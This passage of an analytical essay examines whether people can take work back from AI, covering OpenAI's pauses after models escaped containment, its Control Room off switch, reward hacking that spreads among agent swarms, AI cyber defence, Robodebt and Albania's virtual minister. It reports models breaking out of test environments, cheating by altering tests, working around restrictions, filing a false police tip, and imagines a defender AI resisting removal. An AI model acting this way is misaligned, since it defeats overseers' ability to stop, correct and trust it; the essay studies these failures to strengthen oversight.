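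TASTE rewards agreement with people, so a model could lose points for being right when the researchers were wrong. The contrast with TasteVal is still what one would expect from Carlsmith's sorting of research. Models are already better than experts at getting an answer from few experiments, but only a little better than chance at predicting which safety experiments experienced researchers would think worth running. A laboratory that handed over both choices together would be letting its AIs decide which safety experiments are worth running, though nobody has shown that they decide this well.

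### OpenAI stops its models twice

OpenAI's first pause began after 20 July, when it discovered that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI shut down the service in which models in training run their code, then restored it with many more restrictions. For two weeks it also stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful attempts. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

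A pause that covers one model mostly moves research to other models. On 7 August OpenAI put further restrictions on Astra, a model that it suspected of having critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the computing power going to other models rose by 17.2%. The other models started from a much larger base, so their increase offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI writes that its researchers found other uses for the computing power they could no longer use on Astra.

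The company used the restrictions to give priority to safety and alignment work, moving it into the more secure environments before other work. This is one way a partial pause can help Carlsmith's safety loop catch up with the capability loop, although the work moved to other models could equally be capability research.

The August changes also settled who could stop a run. If the monitoring system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected them to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Staff therefore had authority to stop a model on inconclusive evidence, which OpenBrain's committee in *AI 2027* did not treat as a reason to stop.

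An incident on 20 September, described in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), tested these arrangements. A model training on a search task should have seen only a stored, offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use, and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and it took roughly two and a half more hours to end the run by hand.

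OpenAI had relied on a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the training was safe enough to run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the safety case assumed both that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The second assumption held, as someone noticed the fault quickly. People also had the authority to act, but the means of stopping the run failed. As far as OpenAI's account goes, the model did not resist, yet it ran for hours after an employee knew about the problem. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its August safeguards.

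OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The pause, which did not cover less capable models, lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and frontier training now runs with no live internet access. The company's strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them.

The company has also built a central off switch, which it describes in OpenAI's *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

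1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it can raise an alarm or pause the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identity to Control Room.
3. A model needs permission each time it produces more output. The next time the job asks, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room and refuses.

Output stops within 35 seconds of the instruction. The delay comes from permissions the software stores temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests by default. This design is sensible for containing an AI that might attack its own off switch, because disabling the switch would stop the AI.

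If a working switch of this kind had acted on the first alert in September, the run would have ended after about 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Detecting the escape would have taken almost all of those 16 minutes. Control Room also depends on software and staff that the AI does not control. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, but a company that let the same models maintain the switch would weaken the protection it provides.

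OpenAI's staff did not fully take the research back in either pause. They repaired and tested the containment, moved computing power to other work, and then let the models continue. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI can stop its models for a while, but very little evidence of how well its researchers could do the same work without them. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions where colleagues could get help with their experiments. In a small discouraging sign, attendance fell in 2026 as researchers asked AI agents instead, and one team has stopped holding the sessions.

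### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's pause delayed new work instead of stopping a running system. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that its purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

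Smaller-scale research continued during the pause, so Claude could presumably keep leading its share of it. Anthropic ordered the delay itself, and nobody outside the company could make it wait longer. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. So people used the pause to improve the conditions for the next model, but they did not take back work that Claude had been doing.

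How much time the delay bought depends on how it is measured. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasters modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks.

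The gap probably exists because pretraining is only one part of the work. If researchers and their AIs spend the six weeks improving the design, the January run may produce a better model than a November run would have, and the company recovers much of the lost time. The same thing happened when OpenAI restricted Astra and the computing power moved elsewhere. A laboratory could therefore give up much of its lead and gain very little time for safety, unless it also slows the research around the paused run.

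Lifland and the AI Futures Project want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. Lifland also expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He wants legislation to set a speed limit that would prevent AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

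These pauses weaken one part of the argument from *AI 2027*, because two real companies accepted delays in a race about as close as the one in which OpenBrain's committee voted to carry on. But their evidence was easier to act on. OpenAI had caught its models openly breaking rules, and Anthropic chose when to pause. Neither company has yet had to give up a very capable model because of an ambiguous suspicion.

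### Cheating that spreads between agents

A laboratory that has stopped a faulty AI still has to find out which results to throw away. This is harder when thousands of agents work together, because they read one another's work.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (2026) studied how reward hacking spreads among AI agents. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without properly doing it, for instance by changing a test so that broken code passes. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, and registered the analysis plans in advance. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection. The agents also kept cheating on new tasks.

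Vaid then placed agents in networks of 256. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison alone doesn't show which agent influenced which, but the other experiments make coincidence an unlikely explanation for the gap.

These numbers matter for undoing faulty research because laboratories often check a sample of the work. Sampling estimates the average fault rate fairly well, but it can easily miss a cluster. Suppose 1,000 agents each write one report, and 100 of them had a cheating neighbour. At Vaid's rates, about 44 of those 100 reports would involve cheating, along with 18 of the other 900. A reviewer who knew which agents had seen a cheat could find 71% of the bad reports by reading those agents' 100 reports. Without a record of who read what, the reviewer would have to read 710 reports on average to find as many.

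So a laboratory that wants to be able to undo AI research needs to keep that record from the beginning. It should also keep some groups of agents apart, so that one group can repeat another's work without having seen how it was done. Having agents review their teammates is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because an agent can learn a cheat just by reading it. Vaid's finding about rejected cheats suggests that even a reviewer's note explaining what went wrong could spread cheating to other agents that see it.

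Research agents do cheat outside such experiments. In September OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had published a researcher's access key in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. People found this, perhaps because anyone could see the key, but a subtle error in an alignment experiment leaves no such trace.

The strongest remedy is to discard the model and train a new one. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that escaped in September and planned a fresh run with better alignment. This removes what the model learned in the earlier run, but only because OpenAI knew which run had gone wrong. If the model had already contributed to other projects, someone would have to trace and check those contributions separately.

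Successor models make the tracing much harder. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports the company's warning that if AIs fully design their own successors, a kind of misbehaviour that is rare at first could become more common with each generation while people understand it less and less, and people could eventually lose control of the systems. Anthropic has since begun an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. The wait gives people a chance to find faults before the model helps to build anything else, but it is half as long as the one-month trial Greenblatt suggested.

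## Defensive cybersecurity: finding flaws, repairing them and acting on networks

OpenAI spent part of its pauses repairing the barriers around its models, and it expects models to do most of that kind of work soon. Other organisations also have to decide whether to hand the defence of their own networks to AI. The case for doing so early is that attackers already have AI, defenders may have only minutes to respond, and programmers can test many repairs before using them.

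### Why defenders feel pressed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest hacking test. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. A model first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

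GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert staff would be harder to break into, but at close to that price an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

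Most attackers don't need a model this good. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. Organisations could therefore prevent many of these attacks through ordinary maintenance, without giving an AI any authority over their networks.

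Speed is a better argument for giving AI that authority. The NCSC says AI can let attackers study a target and find its flaws in minutes instead of weeks, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Defenders who have to meet before blocking an intruder may act too late.

Testing provides a more mixed argument for automating defence early. Programmers can repair a copy of a program, check that the attack no longer works, and rerun the tests that the program passed before. This resembles the research with clear measures of success that Carlsmith would automate first. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks clear measures help attackers more. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his reasoning that attackers learn at once whether a break-in worked and lose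 little if it failed. Defenders often get no clear sign of success, and they work on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a bad repair can cause the outage they wanted to prevent. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

His objection is much stronger against letting AI change a running network than against letting it search for flaws or test a repair on a copy.

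### Three levels of authority

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to protect the software its doctors use to log in from home. If the AI is only allowed to report flaws, it tells the staff what it has found. If it is also allowed to write repairs, it drafts a patch, and the staff decide whether to install it. If it has standing permission to change live systems, it can install the patch at 3 a.m. or cut off every remote login without anyone approving that particular action.

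The NCSC makes similar distinctions in its interim guidance on AI agents. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes agents that only suggest actions, agents that act once a human approves each step, and agents that act alone. The more freely an agent acts, the more damage a mistake or a hijacking can do. The NCSC also advises against relying on the model's built-in safety features.

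For the hospital, each increase in authority makes the four requirements for taking back harder to meet:

| | Reporting flaws | Writing repairs | Changing live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | False alarms show up when staff check them; missed flaws need a separate search | Reviewers must spot a weakness in code that otherwise works | Staff may find out only when doctors cannot log in |
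| Authority to withdraw | Staff can ignore a report | Staff can refuse a patch, if they have time to read it | Someone must have the right to overrule the AI at 3 a.m. |
| Means to compel withdrawal | Staff end its access to the code | Staff end its access and restore the earlier version | Staff must cancel permissions that the AI may itself manage |
| Doing the work without the AI | People and older tools search more slowly | Someone must still understand the code | A team must be able to defend the network at any hour |

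When an AI goes from finding and repairing flaws to acting on networks, the biggest change is in how staff can remove it. An AI that only reports flaws or drafts patches controls nothing they need to remove it, but one that manages accounts and network connections may control the tools they would use, as would a payroll system that also manages a firm's passwords.

A hospital can also slide into the highest level without deciding to, if its staff install every patch within a minute of receiving it.

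Even if an AI only reports flaws, its list of unrepaired flaws is as useful to an attacker as to the hospital. If the list leaks, ending the AI's access will not undo the leak.

### Flaws pile up faster than people repair them

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source groups access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic itself also searches open-source software, reports flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and keeps a public ledger.

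Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, found that as of 2 November the ledger listed 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic's total of possible flaws rose by 11,813 and the number marked fixed rose by 15, according to Garrity's article for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

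These figures understate the repairs. As of the same date, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, says the higher figure includes fixes that maintainers released without answering Anthropic's report. He adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Still, 629 is 12% of the flaws reported, so maintainers have a large backlog on either count.

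Findings also queue for review and for reporting to maintainers before they can be repaired. Claude had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". It sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without the same independent check.

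The experience of curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, suggests that reports can be wrong far more often when they skip that check. Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects leaves the checking to maintainers. Of 34 published reports on curl, the maintainers had so far judged 25, rejecting 19 and confirming six as minor flaws, according to VulnCheck. The outside firms rejected only about 6% of the reports they reviewed. The comparison is harsh on Claude, because experts have searched curl's code for years and may have left few flaws to find. The outside firms also count a real flaw as valid even if someone else has already reported it.

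As long as Claude only reports flaws, a maintainer loses some time reading each false alarm. If it had been allowed to install its own repairs, it might have changed curl 19 times to fix flaws that did not exist, and each change could have broken something. Claude also seems to overrate how serious flaws are. Cornelißen mentions an analysis in which it rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. An AI that could shut systems down in response to serious flaws would need to judge severity much more accurately.

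### The pressure to remove the human step

People who find a flaw usually keep it private for a while so that maintainers can repair it before attackers learn of it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this period from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the change, which applies in 2027, was made because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which fits this explanation.

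A volunteer maintainer with a long queue and a 30-day deadline has a strong reason to accept an AI's patch without reading it closely. Anthropic has put $35 million in Claude credits toward organisations that help maintainers secure their projects, according to SecurityWeek. The credits can pay for better triage and patches, but more AI may not help much because too few people can judge the results.

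By November, though, the backlog had done little visible harm. VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Attackers may exploit more, and the unpublished flaws may include worse ones, but this is not yet evidence that people must be taken out of the process.

Organisations with their own staff have also kept up better. In a British government pilot, teams used AI to scan the public code of nine government organisations for a month, spending £13,000 on the models. *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that they found 407 weaknesses, saw no sign that any had been exploited, and repaired all the critical ones. One team had its AI agents challenge one another's findings in six stages, then had a person check every line. The organisers still concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing", because every repair had to go through the usual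 process. In May, Anthropic reported that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

The human bottleneck seems to be worst where maintainers and reviewers are unpaid. Paying them would shorten the queue while keeping human review. Companies can also let AI write more of the fixes while people decide whether to install them. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, suggests fixes that a human must approve before deployment.

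### Permission to act on a live network

Britain is planning a national defence system called Cyber Shield. AI agents would work in pairs, one probing a network for weaknesses and the other defending it in real time. The organisation that owns the network would control them, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) envisages that they may not need human intervention, Computer Weekly reports. The plan also includes automatically blocking known malicious domains and networks across the country, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Fully autonomous repair does not exist yet, and the NCSC has set no timetable.

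Chismon, who works for the same agency, wrote in September that organisations could not yet rely on this kind of defence. He suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Blocking one malicious web address does well on most of these criteria, because it affects few people and staff can unblock the address in seconds. Shutting down a hospital's network does badly, because switching it back on won't undo the harm to a patient whose operation staff had to postpone.

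Standing permission can therefore be narrow. Banks already let software block a card without asking anyone, and a customer who really is buying a fridge in another city can phone to unblock it. The hospital could let its AI block outside addresses for an hour, after which each block would end unless a person renewed it. An attacker might wait out the hour, but the network would return to normal without the staff having to do anything or persuade the AI to lift the block.

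### Agents that went beyond their limits

Narrow permissions help only if the agent keeps to them or something else enforces them. In 2026, agents from several companies got past restrictions that their developers thought were secure.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and accessed real systems. It had disclosed a fourth by 9 September. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

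Models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Martin reports that in most of the cases across all four companies, the models used basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials.

These incidents matter because a defender also has to know where its own network ends. An AI tracing an attack on the hospital might follow it to a small firm's computers, which the attacker had hijacked. If the AI disabled them, it would be using enforcement powers against an innocent third party. The incidents don't show a defender turning on its owner, because the testers had asked for attacks.

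On 9 October Anthropic reported a different set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

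In one of these actions, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable", according to The Business Times. If an AI made an unauthorised change to the hospital's network, staff could build a lot of other work on top of it in two months.

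OpenAI reports that, in its own evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, which should make such incidents rarer. But Astra also broke into a network that Sol never could, so a single lapse by Astra could do more damage.

### When someone else controls the defender

An AI that does exactly what it is told is still dangerous if an intruder can give it instructions. The Record reported that thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 and that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and the only new element in the theft. The attackers could have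 carried out the other steps without AI.

An intruder who takes over an AI tool can use the permissions its owner gave it, and the intruder's actions may be hard to distinguish from the tool's normal work. A security agent is an especially attractive target because it needs access to much of what it protects. Better alignment would not remove this risk, and the owner would have to take the function back from a human with strong reasons to resist.

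### The CrowdStrike outage

Defensive software has already caused a worldwide failure with no attacker or AI agent involved. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where it can detect and block attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty automatic update that crashed computers. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Airlines, hospitals and banks used the software, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

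CrowdStrike had checked the update, but a bug in the checking software let the fault through. The company also sent the update to customers everywhere at once instead of starting with a small group. Relying on automated tests is risky because a test can fail at the same time as the software it checks.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others kept crashing before they could download the fix. Staff often had to go to each machine, start it in a restricted mode and delete one file. Encrypted machines also needed a recovery key, which some organisations had stored on computers that had crashed too. The company's chief executive said that more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July.

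At fifteen minutes each, 8.5 million machines would need about two million hours of work. Repairs went as fast as they did partly because thousands of organisations had their own staff who could reach the machines. The other requirements for taking a function back were also met. The fault was obvious, the owners had the right to delete the file, and nothing in the file prevented its deletion. A less obvious fault, such as a weakness that let intruders in, could have stayed on the same machines for months.

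### If the defender could resist removal

Security software already resists removal to some extent, because intruders often try to switch it off first. Many products require a special code to uninstall them. An AI defender might also have to judge whether an order to shut down comes from the hospital or from an intruder with a stolen password, and it could wrongly refuse a real order. A scheming AI could do so on purpose and claim to suspect an intruder, and the staff might have trouble telling this from an honest mistake.

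Such an AI defender could have obstructed the CrowdStrike repair by changing the recovery keys, restoring the file after staff deleted it, or locking the accounts of the people trying to remove it. Staff could still have cut the power, unless the AI also controlled armed force or the doors to the building. But a hospital cannot leave its computers off for long, and an AI that had copied itself elsewhere would survive the power cut.

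The hospital therefore needs a way to remove the AI that the AI cannot alter, such as separate administrator accounts and recovery keys stored offline. OpenAI's Control Room has a similar purpose and refuses all requests if it breaks down. A hospital can't simply copy that rule, because switching off the AI may let an attacker in. It also needs simpler security tools that work without the AI. The developer in *AI 2027* gave up some independence from its AI when it let Agent-4 help build its network security.

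Owners can let AI report flaws and draft repairs now, because these uses are already helpful and fairly easy to take back. They should practise removing the AI before giving it broad permission over live systems. The hospital could switch it off for a weekend, first on a copy of its network and then on the real one, to see whether its staff can keep the doctors' logins working and keep an attacker out.

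## Administration and government: from benefit decisions to political authority

Governments automated decisions about people long before modern AI, and Australia has already taken one such function back. It took more than four years to stop Robodebt, a scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, even though the system ran on fixed rules and could not learn, plan or resist removal.

### How Robodebt produced debts

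Australians on some benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. From mid-2015 the government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. When the two did not match and the recipient had not supplied better evidence, the system spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights, which officials called income averaging.

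Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year (all amounts are in Australian dollars). For the other half she earns nothing and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She reports all of it correctly. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over the year as $1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the system calculates that the government overpaid her by $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

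Officials had rarely used averaging before, usually with the recipient's agreement and other supporting information, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. Now the government planned to apply it to more than 850,000 possible overpayments and collect over $1 billion. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Disproving a debt could therefore mean finding payslips from a job that ended years earlier.

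*Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee's report, estimates that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, roughly $4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors.

### Why stopping it took four years

Many recipients could see immediately that their debts were wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that tribunal members also rejected the use of averaging in numerous individual cases and that oversight agencies held several inquiries. But each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt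 and left the rule in place, so the department could continue sending notices despite losing cases.

Noticing a fault does little good if the people who hear about it want to keep the system. Ministers had the authority to end Robodebt at any time during those four years. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) quotes the commission's finding of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation.

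A court case finally forced the decision. In 2019 a recipient named Deanna Amato challenged her debt, and the government accepted that it could not lawfully establish the debt solely by averaging tax data. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. BTW Media points out that the government consented to the Federal Court's orders, so no judge decided every question about the scheme after a contested trial, although news reports often say the court ruled the scheme unlawful.

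The other requirements were easy to meet. Officials could stop issuing notices, and the software could not prevent them. Staff could go back to assessing overpayments from payslips and other records, although more slowly. Canada had no comparable way back from Phoenix because it had lost its pay advisers.

Reversing Robodebt therefore depended on a court that was independent of the scheme and on officials who obeyed that court. A government could lose this protection even if it had sensible reasons for automating each office. Suppose the same AI model raised the debts, wrote the department's legal advice, answered complaints and drafted the tribunal's decisions. If it got the law on income averaging wrong, it would probably make the same mistake in all four tasks. Amato might still have won in court, but only if the judge did not also rely on that model.

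### What money could repair

In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled all debts based on averaging. The New Daily (2023) puts the settlement at $1.2 billion. Most of this was money the government returned or stopped claiming, and only $112 million was compensation, a few hundred dollars per person. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation.

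Refunds could not undo all the harm Robodebt caused. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Recipients described their fear when debt collectors contacted them, and two mothers told the commission about sons who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

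Holding people responsible took even longer than compensating the people the scheme had harmed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), its investigation into six people referred by the royal commission, in March 2026, more than ten years after the scheme began.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has gone much further than Australia, at least in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an animated woman, as the world's first virtual minister. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reports that Rama promised public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, would become "100% incorruptible".

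Diella's legal position is much weaker than the title of minister suggests. AI World quotes Article 2 of the presidential decree, which makes the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning". The constitution's provisions on appointing ministers do not mention an AI. When journalists asked President Bajram Begaj about this, he stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post, according to Courthouse News, and the opposition's parliamentary leader called Diella's status unconstitutional. In practice, Rama can overrule Diella or shut it down.

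Diella may make few decisions that anyone could overrule. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT specialist, told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". In February 2026 he still knew of no public evidence that it made decisions by itself. The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but by August it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Albania has so far given Diella a minister's title but left the decisions to humans.

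The year since Diella's appointment has mostly shown how much depends on the people behind the software. In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest for senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. By August prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director but indicted nobody, and authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. Tirana Times distinguishes this investigation from earlier disinformation about Diella, which a Russian television host helped to spread.

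An AI that scores bids would remove some chances for bribery, since bidders couldn't bribe it with cash. It would also give new power to whoever writes the scoring rules, selects the data and maintains the system. A corrupt official could rig hundreds of tenders by changing one weight in the formula, instead of rigging each by hand.

Losing bidders are among the people most likely to notice a problem with a tender decision, if they can see the reasons for it and appeal safely. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Software cannot replace the police and courts that protect people like him.

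The actor Anila Bisha is suing for €1 million over the use of her face for Diella. She says she agreed to lend her image and voice to the portal's chatbot for a year, not to a minister. The government says her claim has no basis.

Rama was still committed to the idea in November 2026, when he told a forum in Paris that Albania aimed to run public procurement entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *"IA do të jetë ndryshim loje", Rama nga Parisi* (2026). A week later, Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* on a second procurement assistant, called Gjoni. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, apparently 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. A United Nations agency will give the central purchasing body six months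 of technical support.

This leaves time to prepare for taking the function back. Officials could continue to score a random sample of tenders without seeing the AI's ranking. Comparing their scores with the AI's would help them find faults, and the practice would maintain the skills they would need if they had to stop using the AI.

### Laws drafted with language models

Legislators have started to use AI with less publicity. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that a British act of parliament contains text written by a large language model. In April 2025, officials working on AI in government read that the United Arab Emirates planned to be the first country to use AI to write laws. One told Dunn they had been tempted to reply that Britain "got there first", but they decided not to publicise it.

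Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a local law written entirely by AI in 2023, and that the French government later built a model to help parliament consider amendments. It adds that a fifth of US state legislative staff reported using AI and another two-fifths were considering it.

Parliaments can amend or repeal a badly drafted law, so they retain both the authority and the means to take this function back. Noticing a fault is harder, particularly if they do not know which passages a model wrote and so cannot look for the same mistake elsewhere. Schneier on Security expresses more concern about who directs the drafting. If legislative offices use AI mainly to turn the wishes of party leaders or interest groups into law, they give up their own power to those people, and AI makes this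 easier without having any authority itself.

### When a state no longer needs its citizens

People can also lose control of government without a coup, a scheming AI or any decision to hand it over. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Governments need people as workers, taxpayers and officials. As AI replaces people in these roles, governments depend on them less and are under less pressure to look after their interests.

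If a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages, a long general strike would ruin it, and it gains from citizens who are healthy, educated and willing to work. If taxes on AI companies later supply 90% of the revenue, a strike would barely reduce it. Citizens may still vote, but they no longer have a threat equivalent to the companies' threat to leave. States that live on oil revenue sometimes have a milder version of this problem, though Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can prevent it.

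Each step in handing government to AI could look harmless, such as a ministry replacing some clerks, a party using AI to write its policies, or voters getting most of their political information from AI. Companies that grow rich from AI can also turn their wealth into political influence by paying for lobbying and shaping public opinion. By the time people object, they may still have the legal authority to take government back but lack the bargaining power and trained officials to do it. The loss is more serious if machines also replace the police and soldiers who might have refused an order.

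Ryan Greenblatt, whose plan for deferring to AIs starts with research, doubted this would happen if developers could make each AI do what its designers intended at little extra cost. He replied when the paper came out that people with loyal AI advisers could notice they were losing influence and act to protect it. He was more worried about a small group using AI to seize power.

This is a good reply to the idea that people would lose power without realizing it. It is less convincing about bargaining power, because an adviser can tell a citizen that the government no longer needs her, but knowing this would not restore her leverage. She would have to use her vote while it still mattered, for example to win a legal share in the income from AI.

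### The case for handing over political authority

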